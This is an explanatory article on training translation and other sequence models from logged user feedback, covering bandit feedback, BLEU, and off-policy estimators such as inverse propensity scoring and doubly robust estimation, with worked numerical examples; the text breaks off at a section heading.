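# Learning from logged user feedback: bandit methods, noisy ratings and the bias of the logging system in translation and other sequence models

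## What a log of user feedback records, and why it is called bandit feedback

Many programs that translate text, answer questions or complete code record what users do with their output. For example, a customer might give a translated product title two stars, a reader might copy a translation into an email, or a programmer might delete a suggested line. These records cost the operator little and accumulate quickly. Learning from logged user feedback means trying to train a better system from them.

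Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) wrote in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that operators used their logs mainly for a one-off check of the deployed system, for instance to find serious errors or to decide whether to replace it. They considered this a lost opportunity, because the same records could serve as training data. Most of the attempts they reported to train on logs came from machine translation and from semantic parsing, the task of turning a question into a database query.

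### The model as a policy

The systems in question are sequence-to-sequence models. Each maps an input sequence, such as a German sentence, to an output sequence, such as an English one. The model builds its output from left to right out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already in place. The probability of a whole output **y** for an input **x** is the product of these steps:

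$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid \mathbf{x}) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid \mathbf{x}, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_n \mid \mathbf{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the output in order, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. If the three tokens of an output have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole output has probability 0.27. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ a policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to all the outputs it could produce for an input. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving rewards.

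A translation system may have a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and an output may easily run to 100 tokens, so Kreutzer and colleagues calculate that there are 30,000<sup>100</sup> possible outputs, a number with 448 digits. Almost all of these are gibberish. In semantic parsing, there may be exactly one query that returns the right answer. Blind trial would never find the good outputs in such a space, so developers usually train the model on some correct examples first. This training concentrates the model's probability on plausible text, and user feedback can then refine the model.

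### One record, one pull of the lever

A log of $T$ reactions is, in its simplest form, a list of triples:

$$(\mathbf{x}_1, \tilde{\mathbf{y}}_1, \delta_1),\quad (\mathbf{x}_2, \tilde{\mathbf{y}}_2, \delta_2),\quad \dots,\quad (\mathbf{x}_T, \tilde{\mathbf{y}}_T, \delta_T)$$

The $t$-th triple contains an input $\mathbf{x}_t$, the output $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t$ shown to the user, and a reward $\delta_t$, the number the operator assigns to the user's reaction. For example, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) uses eBay records that contain a product title, its machine translation and the stars that users gave the translation. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, one star becomes 0, three stars 0.5 and five stars 1. Some logs also include the propensity, the probability with which the system chose the output it showed.

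The logging policy is the system that was in service at the time and produced the output in each record. The target policy is the system that developers want to evaluate or train from the log. It may well start as a copy of the logging policy, but training changes the probabilities it assigns to outputs.

The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) explains it with a gambler who faces several of these machines and does not know which pays best. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees what that machine pays, but not what the others would have paid. The gambler therefore has to divide the rounds between exploration (trying machines whose payout is uncertain) and exploitation (playing the one that has paid best so far).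 Online advertising has the same structure, since a website can learn how often people click on a new advertisement only by displaying it, perhaps in place of one that already does well.

In translation, every possible output for a sentence is an arm, so each new sentence has its own set of arms. Bandit feedback is a score for the one output that the user saw, with no information about the alternatives. A two-star rating for a translation does not show which words were wrong, what a correct translation would be, or whether the user would have given another version four stars.

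### Correct answers and paired comparisons

Ordinary supervised training uses references, which are correct outputs written by people. A reference is much more informative than a score because it specifies what the output should have been at every position, but it takes a skilled person to write one. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Stefan Riezler, Heidelberg University, 2019) compares the situation to that of a translation student who occasionally gets a model translation from the teacher but usually hears only how good the attempt was.

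Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting chat assistants to people's preferences, typically relies on comparisons. Annotators, usually paid, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes how developers usually collect prompts with a chosen and a rejected response, train a reward model to predict such choices, and then train the language model to score highly on the reward model without drifting too far from its starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this is also a bandit problem, called a "dueling" bandit, in which the feedback compares arms.

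In a deployed product, it is more practical to ask users to judge one output than to compare two. Sokolov and colleagues point out that paired feedback takes twice as much effort, and users who are short of time may not give it. For example, a shopper who wants to know what a listing offers has little reason to read two translations of it.

*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) finds no marked algorithmic difference between the earlier work on interactive translation and the use of RLHF on large language models. In both, the model produces an output, receives a numerical score and is updated. The data differ more, because a reward model can score as many outputs per prompt as the developer wants to generate, while a user scores only one.

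### Whole outputs and single tokens as actions

In the bandit setting, a complete output is a single action. Reinforcement learning can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that this finer description often adds nothing for language models, because appending a token has a fully predictable result and the only meaningful reward comes when the output is complete. The process therefore reduces to a prompt, one action and one reward.

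Both descriptions are in use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how they differ in code. A bandit program computes one number for the whole response and applies it to every token. A token-level program trains an additional model to estimate how promising each partial text is, so different tokens receive different credit. The reward is still a judgement on the entire response.

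With a single reward for a sentence, training reinforces all its words equally, including a wrong word in an otherwise good translation. If the log shows which words a user objected to, each word can have its own reward. The bandit view assumes that an action has no influence on the next input, which is reasonable for separate product titles but less so for a conversation, where a poor answer shapes the user's next message.

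### Learning online and learning from a stored log

In online learning, the system updates itself after each reaction. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition of this kind that Amazon and Heidelberg University organised. Each system requested a German product description, sent back one English translation, received a score and adjusted its parameters. It had to submit a translation before it could request the next sentence, and it could not try the same sentence twice. The training phase covered about 1.3 million sentences.

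A typical update in such a system has the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t \mid \mathbf{x}_t)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in parameter space that makes the output $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t$ more probable. The higher the reward, the larger the push. Any one step may go the wrong way, but the steps point towards higher expected reward on average, provided that the current policy itself drew the output at random according to its own probabilities.

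Offline learning separates collecting feedback from training. The deployed system stays fixed while the log grows, and developers train a new system, the target policy, from the stored records. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, call this counterfactual learning, because the target policy did not choose the outputs that users reacted to. The condition behind the online update therefore no longer holds, and developers must estimate how well the target policy would have done from feedback on a different system's outputs.

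Operators have accepted this complication for several reasons. The eBay researchers wanted to test every update before customers saw it, and the Heidelberg University essay adds that commercial systems must respond quickly, which leaves little time for training between responses. Feedback can also be hostile. Kreutzer and colleagues point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. Even honest feedback is risky if developers misread it, for example by crediting the wrong part of an output, or if the users who respond differ from those who don't. A system that updates immediately may get worse before anybody notices. Online learning also needs exploration, which means showing some users outputs that the system does not rate as the best.

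The boundary depends partly on how long the operator waits between collecting reactions and releasing a retrained model. The code editor Cursor, for instance, has cut this wait to hours.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, for example by clicking on stars or a thumbs-up button. Implicit feedback is a signal that the operator infers from what the user does anyway. At eBay, clicks on translated titles in search results served as implicit feedback. A translation service can also count copying a translation unchanged as approval and correcting it as disapproval.

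Explicit ratings seem to need less interpretation, but few people give them, and asking for them interrupts the user. Implicit signals are plentiful, but interpreting them requires guessing the user's motives. Someone who copies a translation may be satisfied with it, or may plan to fix it in another program. What users write in a conversation can also serve as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, drew training signals from users' follow-up messages to chatbots and found that these signals improved answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

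Researchers now also look for implicit signals in users' physical behavior. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they read chatbot answers, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. More than a third of the predictions were still wrong, and an ordinary product would need to ask its users before filming them.

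### BLEU, the yardstick of the translation experiments

To tell whether training has helped, the translation studies mostly rely on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain the calculation. For runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words, one finds the share of the machine translation's runs that also occur in the reference ($p_1$ to $p_4$). A cap on the counts keeps a system from gaining by repeating a matching word. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty for translations that are too short:

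$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

with $c$ for the length of the machine translation and $r$ for that of the reference. Suppose the reference is "the lamp comes with a black metal stand":

| Machine translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lamp comes with a black metal shade | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 84 |
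| a black metal stand is included with the lamp | 7/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 37 |

The translation that names the wrong part scores more than twice as high as the correct paraphrase. Such scoring errors tend to average out over a large set of sentences. On a Chinese-English test set, Papineni and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 between BLEU and the judgements of two groups of readers.

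There is no such averaging for single sentences, and many of the experiments use single-sentence BLEU as a substitute for the user. The researchers take a text with a reference translation, hide the reference, and give the learning system only the score of its own translation. The Amazon competition worked this way, with references that professional editors had reworded to suit the shop. For example, the reference for "Brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" was "40 hour minimum burn time". A literal translation, "burn time: at least 40 hours", shares no run of three words with that reference, so it would have scored zero if the organisers had not replaced zero counts with a small constant.

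Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust BLEU. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle includes "Stop Using BLEU", recommended metrics based on neural networks. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported more mixed results. In ranking whole translation systems, BLEU's agreement with human raters was 0.770 out of a maximum of 1, against 0.849 for the language model GPT-4.1. Neither did especially well at ranking translations of individual passages, though BLEU was ahead, by 0.543 to 0.489.

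In 2016, Sokolov and colleagues used simulated feedback to adapt a translation system trained on European Parliament debates to news commentary. Its BLEU on news commentary rose from 25.79 to 27.05 with a single score per sentence and to 27.31 with paired comparisons, while a system trained on news references reached 28.54. Single scores thus closed a little under half of the gap, but the simulated user always applied the same standard and never tired.

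### Two difficulties

Real logs are harder to learn from than that simulation, partly because they over-represent the outputs that the old system favoured, as Lawrence and colleagues note. For example, the German word "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock. If the old system always wrote "castle", a hardware shop's log will contain many poor ratings for "castle" and none at all for "lock". A new system can learn from this log that "castle" is a poor choice, but not what to write instead.

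Users' reactions may not measure quality. Most inputs have several good outputs, and people judge them differently according to taste and circumstance. Users may also be reacting to something else, such as the product in the picture. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict users' rewards and using it to score the outputs that nobody has rated. This would fill the gaps in the log, but the model would learn from the same doubtful reactions. They wrote that researchers had yet to measure whether such a model would smooth out users' errors or add a bias of its own.

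## How to judge a new system from an old system's log

The most direct way to find out whether a new translation system is better than the old one is to release it to some users and compare their reactions. But this takes time, and if the new system is poor, those users get poor translations. Off-policy evaluation avoids both problems by estimating from the existing log how well the new system would have done. Most of the methods come from online advertising and web search, where companies have the same problem with logs of clicks.

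A small example is enough to show how the methods work and where they fail. Suppose that many users submit the same sentence, which has two plausible translations, A and B. Users' reactions to A are worth a reward of 0.5 and reactions to B a reward of 0.9. The old system prefers A and the new one prefers B:

| Translation | Reward | Probability under the old system | Probability under the new system | New divided by old |
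|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The new system's true value, the average reward it would earn, is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The operator does not know this number and has only a log of 100 records from the old system, 80 with A and 20 with B. The logged rewards average 0.58, which is a correct estimate of the old system's value but far too low for the new one, because the log contains mostly A.

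### Inverse propensity scoring

The remedy is to count each record more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less often the new system would have produced that output. Survey statisticians do something similar when some groups answer less often than others: they give more weight to the answers of people who were unlikely to respond. (The same idea can correct for users who rarely react to outputs at all.) For a log of outputs, the weight of a record is the last column of the table, the target policy's probability divided by the propensity. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) averages the weighted rewards:

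$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,\delta_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t \mid \mathbf{x}_t)}{p_t}$$

Here $\pi$ is the target policy, $p_t$ is the propensity of the logged output and $n$ is the number of records. In the example, the 80 records of A contribute 80 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10, and the 20 records of B contribute 20 × 4 × 0.9 = 72. Dividing the sum by 100 gives 0.82, the true value.

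This is not a coincidence of the numbers. For a given input, the logging policy produces output $\mathbf{y}$ with probability $\mu(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$, so the expected weighted reward of one record is

$$\sum_{\mathbf{y}:\,\mu(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})>0} \mu(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\,\frac{\pi(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})}{\mu(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})}\,\delta(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) \;=\; \sum_{\mathbf{y}:\,\mu(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})>0} \pi(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\,\delta(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$$

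The propensity cancels, so the right-hand side is the target policy's expected reward for this input, provided the sum includes every output the target policy might produce. Averaging over inputs gives the target policy's value. IPS is therefore unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average over many possible logs, although any single estimate may be wrong.

The most important condition for the proof is support, which means that, for every input, the logging policy must give positive probability to every output the target policy may produce. The propensities must also be correct, so the operator should store them when the system produces the output. The inputs in the log must also resemble those the new system will receive. The main attraction of IPS is that none of this requires knowing why users like B better.

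### A few records can decide the estimate

The 20 records of B contribute 0.72 of the 0.82 in the example. If B appeared only 10 times in 100 by chance, IPS would give (90 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 10 × 4 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.47, and the operator would conclude that the new system is worse than the old one. If B appeared 30 times, the estimate would be 1.17, which is higher than any reward a user can give.

Deviations this large are rare in the example, but smaller ones are common. The IPS estimate from 100 records has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the operator released the new system and averaged 100 reactions to it, the standard deviation would be 0.016. IPS would need about 75 times as many records to match that precision. The variance grows as the two systems differ more, and it has no upper limit because a propensity close to zero makes the weight arbitrarily large.

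This problem is much worse for text. The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the new system gives each token of a 50-token translation a probability 10% higher than the old system did, the record's weight is 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. If each probability is 10% lower, the weight is about 0.005. So even when the two systems differ only slightly at each token, a few records can determine the result while most hardly count. Cursor largely avoids this weighting by collecting fresh data from each new version of its model.

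A common response is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit $M$ with $M$. This bounds the influence of any single record but biases the estimate. With $M = 2$, the standard deviation in the example falls by half, to 0.07, but B now counts half as much as it should, so the estimate for the representative log is 0.46 instead of 0.82. That is below the old system's 0.58, so an operator who relied on it would keep the worse system.

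More data does not repair this bias. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, derived which policy each estimator would lead to if the log were infinitely large. With a related form of clipping, which raises small propensities to a minimum, that policy tends to choose outputs that the old system already produced often. If the minimum is 0.5, B in the example scores 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36 and A scores 0.5, so training would settle on A no matter how many users had preferred B.

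Each token can also be given its own weight instead of multiplying the ratios. In the 50-token translation, every weight would then be 1.1 instead of 117. But a token's ratio corrects only for the choice at that position, given the words before it. Those earlier words still occur as often as the old system wrote them, so the estimate is biased. Researchers on search and advertising make a similar trade-off when they evaluate lists of results position by position, assuming that a click on one item does not depend on the others. That assumption may be tolerable for advertisements, but the value of a word in a translation depends heavily on its neighbours. For example, "lock" is a good translation of "Schloss" after "bicycle" but not after "medieval".

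### Self-normalisation

The weights can indicate a problem even when the rewards are unknown. If the support condition holds, their expected average is exactly 1, by the same cancellation as in the proof above. In the log with only 10 records of B, the weights add up to 90 × 0.25 + 10 × 4 = 62.5 instead of 100.

The self-normalised estimator, which Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, brought to learning from logs, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

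$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{t} w_t\,\delta_t}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

For the unlucky log this gives 47.25 / 62.5 = 0.76, much closer to 0.82 than the 0.47 from plain IPS. The result is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it always stays within their range. Adding 1 to every reward adds exactly 1 to the estimate, which is not true of IPS on a finite log.

The estimate has a small bias, because the ratio of two averages is not the average of the ratios. Swaminathan and Joachims proved that it still converges to the true value as the log grows, if the logging policy gives every output a positive probability.

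Self-normalisation has become a standard choice, partly because it has no settings to tune. More recent work suggests that it is not the best one. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared it with an estimator that subtracts a constant baseline $\beta$ from every reward and adds it back at the end:

$$\hat V_{\beta}(\pi) = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} w_t\,(\delta_t - \beta)$$

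They proved that on large logs self-normalisation is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to the target policy's own value, which usually does not give the lowest variance. The variance is lowest when $\beta$ is the covariance of $w_t$ and $w_t\delta_t$ divided by the variance of $w_t$, and the operator can estimate both from the log. With bounded rewards and weights, the resulting estimator's error is at most that of self-normalisation plus a remainder that shrinks quickly as the log grows.

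In the example the best baseline is 0.927, and it gives exactly 0.82 even from the log with 10 records of B. Real logs will not give such an exact result, because the example has a single input, two outputs and users who never disagree. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a stable default for very small logs. The difference also matters little when the old and new systems are similar.

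### Doubly robust estimation

All the methods so far use only the rewards in the log. The direct method instead averages a reward estimator's predictions over the new system's outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues suggested this kind of model for outputs nobody has rated. Suppose the estimator correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 for A but predicts 0.7 for B, perhaps because it saw fewer examples of B. The estimated value of the new system is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. This estimate hardly varies from log to log, but it is wrong, and it will stay wrong if the model cannot represent what users like about B.

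The danger is greater when developers use the reward estimator to choose outputs than when they use it only to evaluate a given system. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, tried this with a month of records from an online advertising company, which had about 880,000 different advertisements. They trained a model to predict clicks and then selected the advertisement with the highest prediction for each page. The estimated value of this selection method was zero. The researchers checked whether the selections were good advertisements that the company had never tried, and found them implausible. A program that searches a large set for the highest predicted reward tends to choose the outputs whose rewards are most overestimated.

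Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the direct method with IPS. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the predicted rewards and uses the log to correct the prediction errors. For a target policy that chooses at random among several outputs, it has the form

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_{\mathbf{y}}\pi(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}_t)\,\hat\delta(\mathbf{x}_t,\mathbf{y}) + w_t\big(\delta_t - \hat\delta(\mathbf{x}_t,\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t)\big)\Big]$$

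where $\hat\delta$ is the reward estimator. In the example, the direct part is 0.66. The prediction for A is correct, so A's records add nothing. Each of the 20 records of B shows an error of 0.2 and has a weight of 4, so together they add 20 × 4 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.16. The corrected value is 0.82. For text, developers cannot sum over all possible outputs, so they approximate the inner sum with a sample or a shortlist.

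The next table shows the estimates for logs of 100 records with different numbers of B:

| Records of B | IPS | Self-normalised IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1.17 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The doubly robust estimate varies much less than plain IPS because the large weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole rewards. Dudík and colleagues give an exact formula for the variance. For a new system that always chose B, the part of the variance due to the weights would be 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 per record with IPS and 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 with the doubly robust estimator.

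The doubly robust estimator is named for a second advantage. Its bias is the average product of two errors, one in the predicted reward and one in the propensity, so it vanishes if either error is zero. If the operator had wrongly recorded the old system's probabilities as 0.75 and 0.25, IPS would give 0.68 on the representative log, while the doubly robust estimator would give 0.79. If both errors are large, however, their product is also large, and the doubly robust estimate may be no better than IPS or the reward predictions alone.

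Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine public classification datasets. They turned these into artificial logs by revealing, for each example, only whether one randomly chosen label was right. The direct method was clearly biased on these logs, while IPS and doubly robust estimation were not. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than the IPS estimates. The test was favourable in that every label had the same known probability of appearing in the log.

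### From evaluation to training

IPS works less well for training a new system than for evaluating one fixed candidate, because a search for the policy with the highest estimate will find policies whose estimates are too high by chance. Policies that differ greatly from the old system have the most variable estimates, so they are the most likely to be chosen by mistake.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed to subtract a penalty for this uncertainty. Their paper is written in terms of losses, but in terms of rewards the principle is to choose the policy that maximises

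$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\text{Var}}_M(\pi)}{n}}$$

where $\hat V_M$ is the IPS estimate with weights clipped at $M$, the variance is that of the clipped, weighted rewards in the log, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with 20 records of B and no effective clipping, the new system scores 0.82 and the old one 0.58 before the penalty. With $\lambda = 2$, the scores become 0.54 and 0.55, so the method would narrowly keep the old system. With four times as many records in the same proportions, the penalty would halve and the new system would win clearly. The method thus demands more evidence for a bigger change.

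A mathematical guarantee motivates the penalty. Assume rewards between 0 and 1, at least 16 records, a fixed logging policy with known propensities, and inputs drawn independently from one distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, every policy in the class satisfies

$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V_M(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\text{Var}}_M(\pi)\,Q}{n}} - \frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}, \qquad Q = \log\frac{10\,\mathcal N}{\gamma}$$

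where $\mathcal N$ measures how many substantially different policies the class contains. The constants are too large for a small log. In the example, with only two candidate policies and $\gamma = 0.05$, the last term alone is more than 3, on a reward scale that ends at 1. In practice, developers would take the form of the penalty from the theorem and choose $M$ and $\lambda$ by testing on held-out records.

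The penalty does not prevent another failure, which Swaminathan and Joachims call propensity overfitting. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000 possible outputs. For each input, one output has a reward of 2 and the others have a reward of 1. The logging policy picks outputs at random, so each propensity is 1/1,000. If no input occurs twice in the log, a policy can memorise the logged output for each input. Every record then has a weight of 1,000, and the policy's IPS estimate is at least 1,000, although no policy can have an average reward above 2 and nearly all of this policy's outputs may be poor.

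A policy that memorises the log raises its estimate by enlarging the weights rather than by finding better outputs. If all rewards are negative, training instead favours policies that avoid the logged outputs. Under self-normalisation, multiplying all the weights by 1,000 does not change the estimate, so memorising the log no longer raises it in this way. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that policies can still raise their estimates in other ways without finding better outputs.

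### Logs without exploration

Kreutzer and colleagues note that commercial translation systems generally show the most probable output, so that users never see one the system ranks lower. In the example, a deterministic old system would show A every time. A's propensity is then 1 and its weight 0.2, and IPS returns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a system whose true value is 0.82, because it in effect gives B a reward of zero. Self-normalised IPS returns 0.5, the reward of A. The doubly robust estimate is whatever the reward estimator predicts, since the log has no records of B to correct it.

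*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) points out that no formula can evaluate a new policy from an old policy's log if the old policy always chooses one action and the new policy always chooses another. The paper also proves that evaluation can be impossible even if the log contains plenty of examples of every action.

Their proof constructs two worlds that produce the same log. For example, an English-German translation system might have to choose between the formal "Sie" and the informal "du". Half the customers are businesses, which always get "Sie", and half are private customers, who always get "du", so each form appears in half the records. A new system would use "du" for businesses and "Sie" for private customers.

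| Customer | Old system's choice and reward | New system's choice | Its reward in world 1 | Its reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | "Sie", 0 | "du" | 0 | 1 |
| Private | "du", 1 | "Sie" | 0 | 1 |

The new system's value is 0 in one world and 1 in the other, but the logs are identical, so no estimator can distinguish the two worlds, however many records are logged. The support condition must therefore hold separately for each input, and it is not enough for each output to occur somewhere in the log.

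However, Langford and colleagues also proved that a deterministic log is sufficient if the old policy's choices do not depend on the current input and each action occurs often enough. The choices may even depend on earlier rewards. A website that rotates its advertisements regardless of the page would qualify, but a translation system would not, because its output has to depend on the sentence.

A more useful exception applies to an operator that has changed systems over time. If one version always produced A and a later version always produced B, and each handled half of the requests, the combined log looks as if a single system had chosen between them at random. Strehl and colleagues proved that such a log can support unbiased evaluation if the inputs come from the same distribution throughout and the policies are fixed in advance rather than learned from the same data. The proof covers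 only outputs that at least one version produced for the given input.

This paper's main result is positive, but later authors, including Kreutzer and colleagues, cite it for an impossibility result. That result is a remark in the conclusion that no estimator works in general if the logging policy both adapts to earlier feedback and depends on the current input.

Strehl and colleagues estimated each propensity as the output's frequency over the whole log and raised very small values to a minimum $\tau$. If the estimated propensities are correct, the expected estimate is never higher than the new policy's true value, but it may be much lower, as the 0.10 in the example is. The estimate is safe in that it does not overstate the value of an untried output, but a developer who trained on it would never discover B.

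The published version of *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, by Strehl, Langford and colleagues, includes a test against a known answer. They used 64.7 million visits to the Yahoo! front page during which the site had picked its main news story at random, so they could calculate a policy's true click rate. They then extracted the records that a deterministic learning program would have produced, and estimated the same click rate from those alone. The estimates were reasonably accurate for a wide range of $\tau$, but too low when $\tau$ was large and too high when it was extremely small. The method worked even though the program had learned from earlier clicks, which violated one of the conditions of the proof. But the site had only about 20 stories to choose from at any time, and the program tried many of them.

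### Very large output spaces and language models

Recent work has tried to relax the requirement that the old and new systems produce exactly the same outputs. One approach groups similar outputs into clusters and computes the weights from the probabilities of whole clusters. If the old system rarely produced a particular output but often produced others in its cluster, the weight stays moderate. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that limiting the weights is often insufficient when there are very many actions, and that clustering reduces the variance. However, the estimator cannot distinguish between outputs in the same cluster. Aouali and Sakhi show that a policy trained this way learns which cluster is best on average, but not which output to choose within it.

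Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, applied a similar idea to text from a language model. The model stays fixed, and the policy chooses a prompt for each user, for example to generate a film description that will appeal to them. The log contains the prompt, the generated text and the user's reaction. Kiyohara and colleagues compare how often the old and new policies lead to texts similar to the one in the log, whereas ordinary IPS would compare how often they choose a given prompt. One reaction therefore provides information about every prompt that tends to produce similar texts.

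This weakens the support condition, because the old policy need not have used the same prompt as long as it had some chance of producing a similar text. Kiyohara and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in performance in an experiment with a full language model. However, the users were simulated, and the method assumes that similar texts get similar rewards. That seems plausible for the general style of a film description, but in a product translation, changing one word from "stand" to "shade" makes the description wrong.

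Aouali and Sakhi question whether better estimators are the right goal at all. They argue that IPS-type objectives are hard to maximise when there are many possible outputs, even if the estimates are accurate. Training can stall for a number of steps that grows in proportion to the number of outputs, and the number of poor solutions where it can get stuck may grow exponentially. They compared these objectives with a simpler one, which maximises the logarithm of the logged outputs' probabilities, each multiplied by a weight $g_t$ that depends on the reward and the propensity:

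$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t g_t \log \pi(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t \mid \mathbf{x}_t)$$

This objective does not estimate the new system's value, so an operator cannot use it to decide whether to release the system. But for simple linear models, every local maximum is also a global maximum. On recommendation datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and one million items, Aouali and Sakhi found that how easy an objective was to optimise predicted the trained policy's quality better than how accurately it estimated value. A sentence has far more than a million possible translations, and the guarantee for linear models does not extend to neural networks, but the result suggests that the best estimator for judging a system may not be the best objective for training one.

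In some cases, propensities add nothing. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, adapted small language models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The simulated log recorded only whether the chosen option was right. Yuan trained the model to predict this outcome, a version of the direct method. With 5,000 records, it was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than a model trained only on the answers that had turned out to be right, and 1.5 points less accurate than one trained on complete labels. Adding propensity weights did not help.

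The chance that an option is right for a given question does not depend on how often the old system chose it, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn this chance from unweighted records, as long as every option has some probability of appearing. Yuan ensured this by having the simulated logging system pick an option uniformly at random 10% of the time. An operator could do the same with a short list of topics with little harm, but a uniformly random translation would be gibberish.

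## Statistical machine translation: learning from logs without exploration

Commercial translation services usually log only their system's top translations, so every propensity is 1 and the guarantees behind off-policy evaluation no longer hold. Lawrence and colleagues still trained new translation systems on simulated logs of this kind, and the new systems scored up to 2 BLEU higher than the old ones.

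### A model with a dozen weights

They used statistical machine translation, the usual method before neural networks. Such a system assembles candidate translations from pieces it has found in translated texts and describes each candidate by a list of numbers, called features. One feature, for example, measures how natural the English is according to a separate language model. The system multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the totals into probabilities:

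$$\pi_w(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, w\cdot\phi(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})}}{\sum_{\mathbf{y}'} e^{\alpha\, w\cdot\phi(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}')}}$$

Here $\phi(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$ is the list of features, $w$ is the list of weights, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring candidate. Lawrence and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 because a value above 1 favours models that do well when they output only their top translation.

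Training on the log changes only the system's weights, of which there were 12 in one experiment and 14 in the other. The system can learn to rely more on the language model, for instance, but it cannot learn a new word.

### Why the plain objective copies the old system

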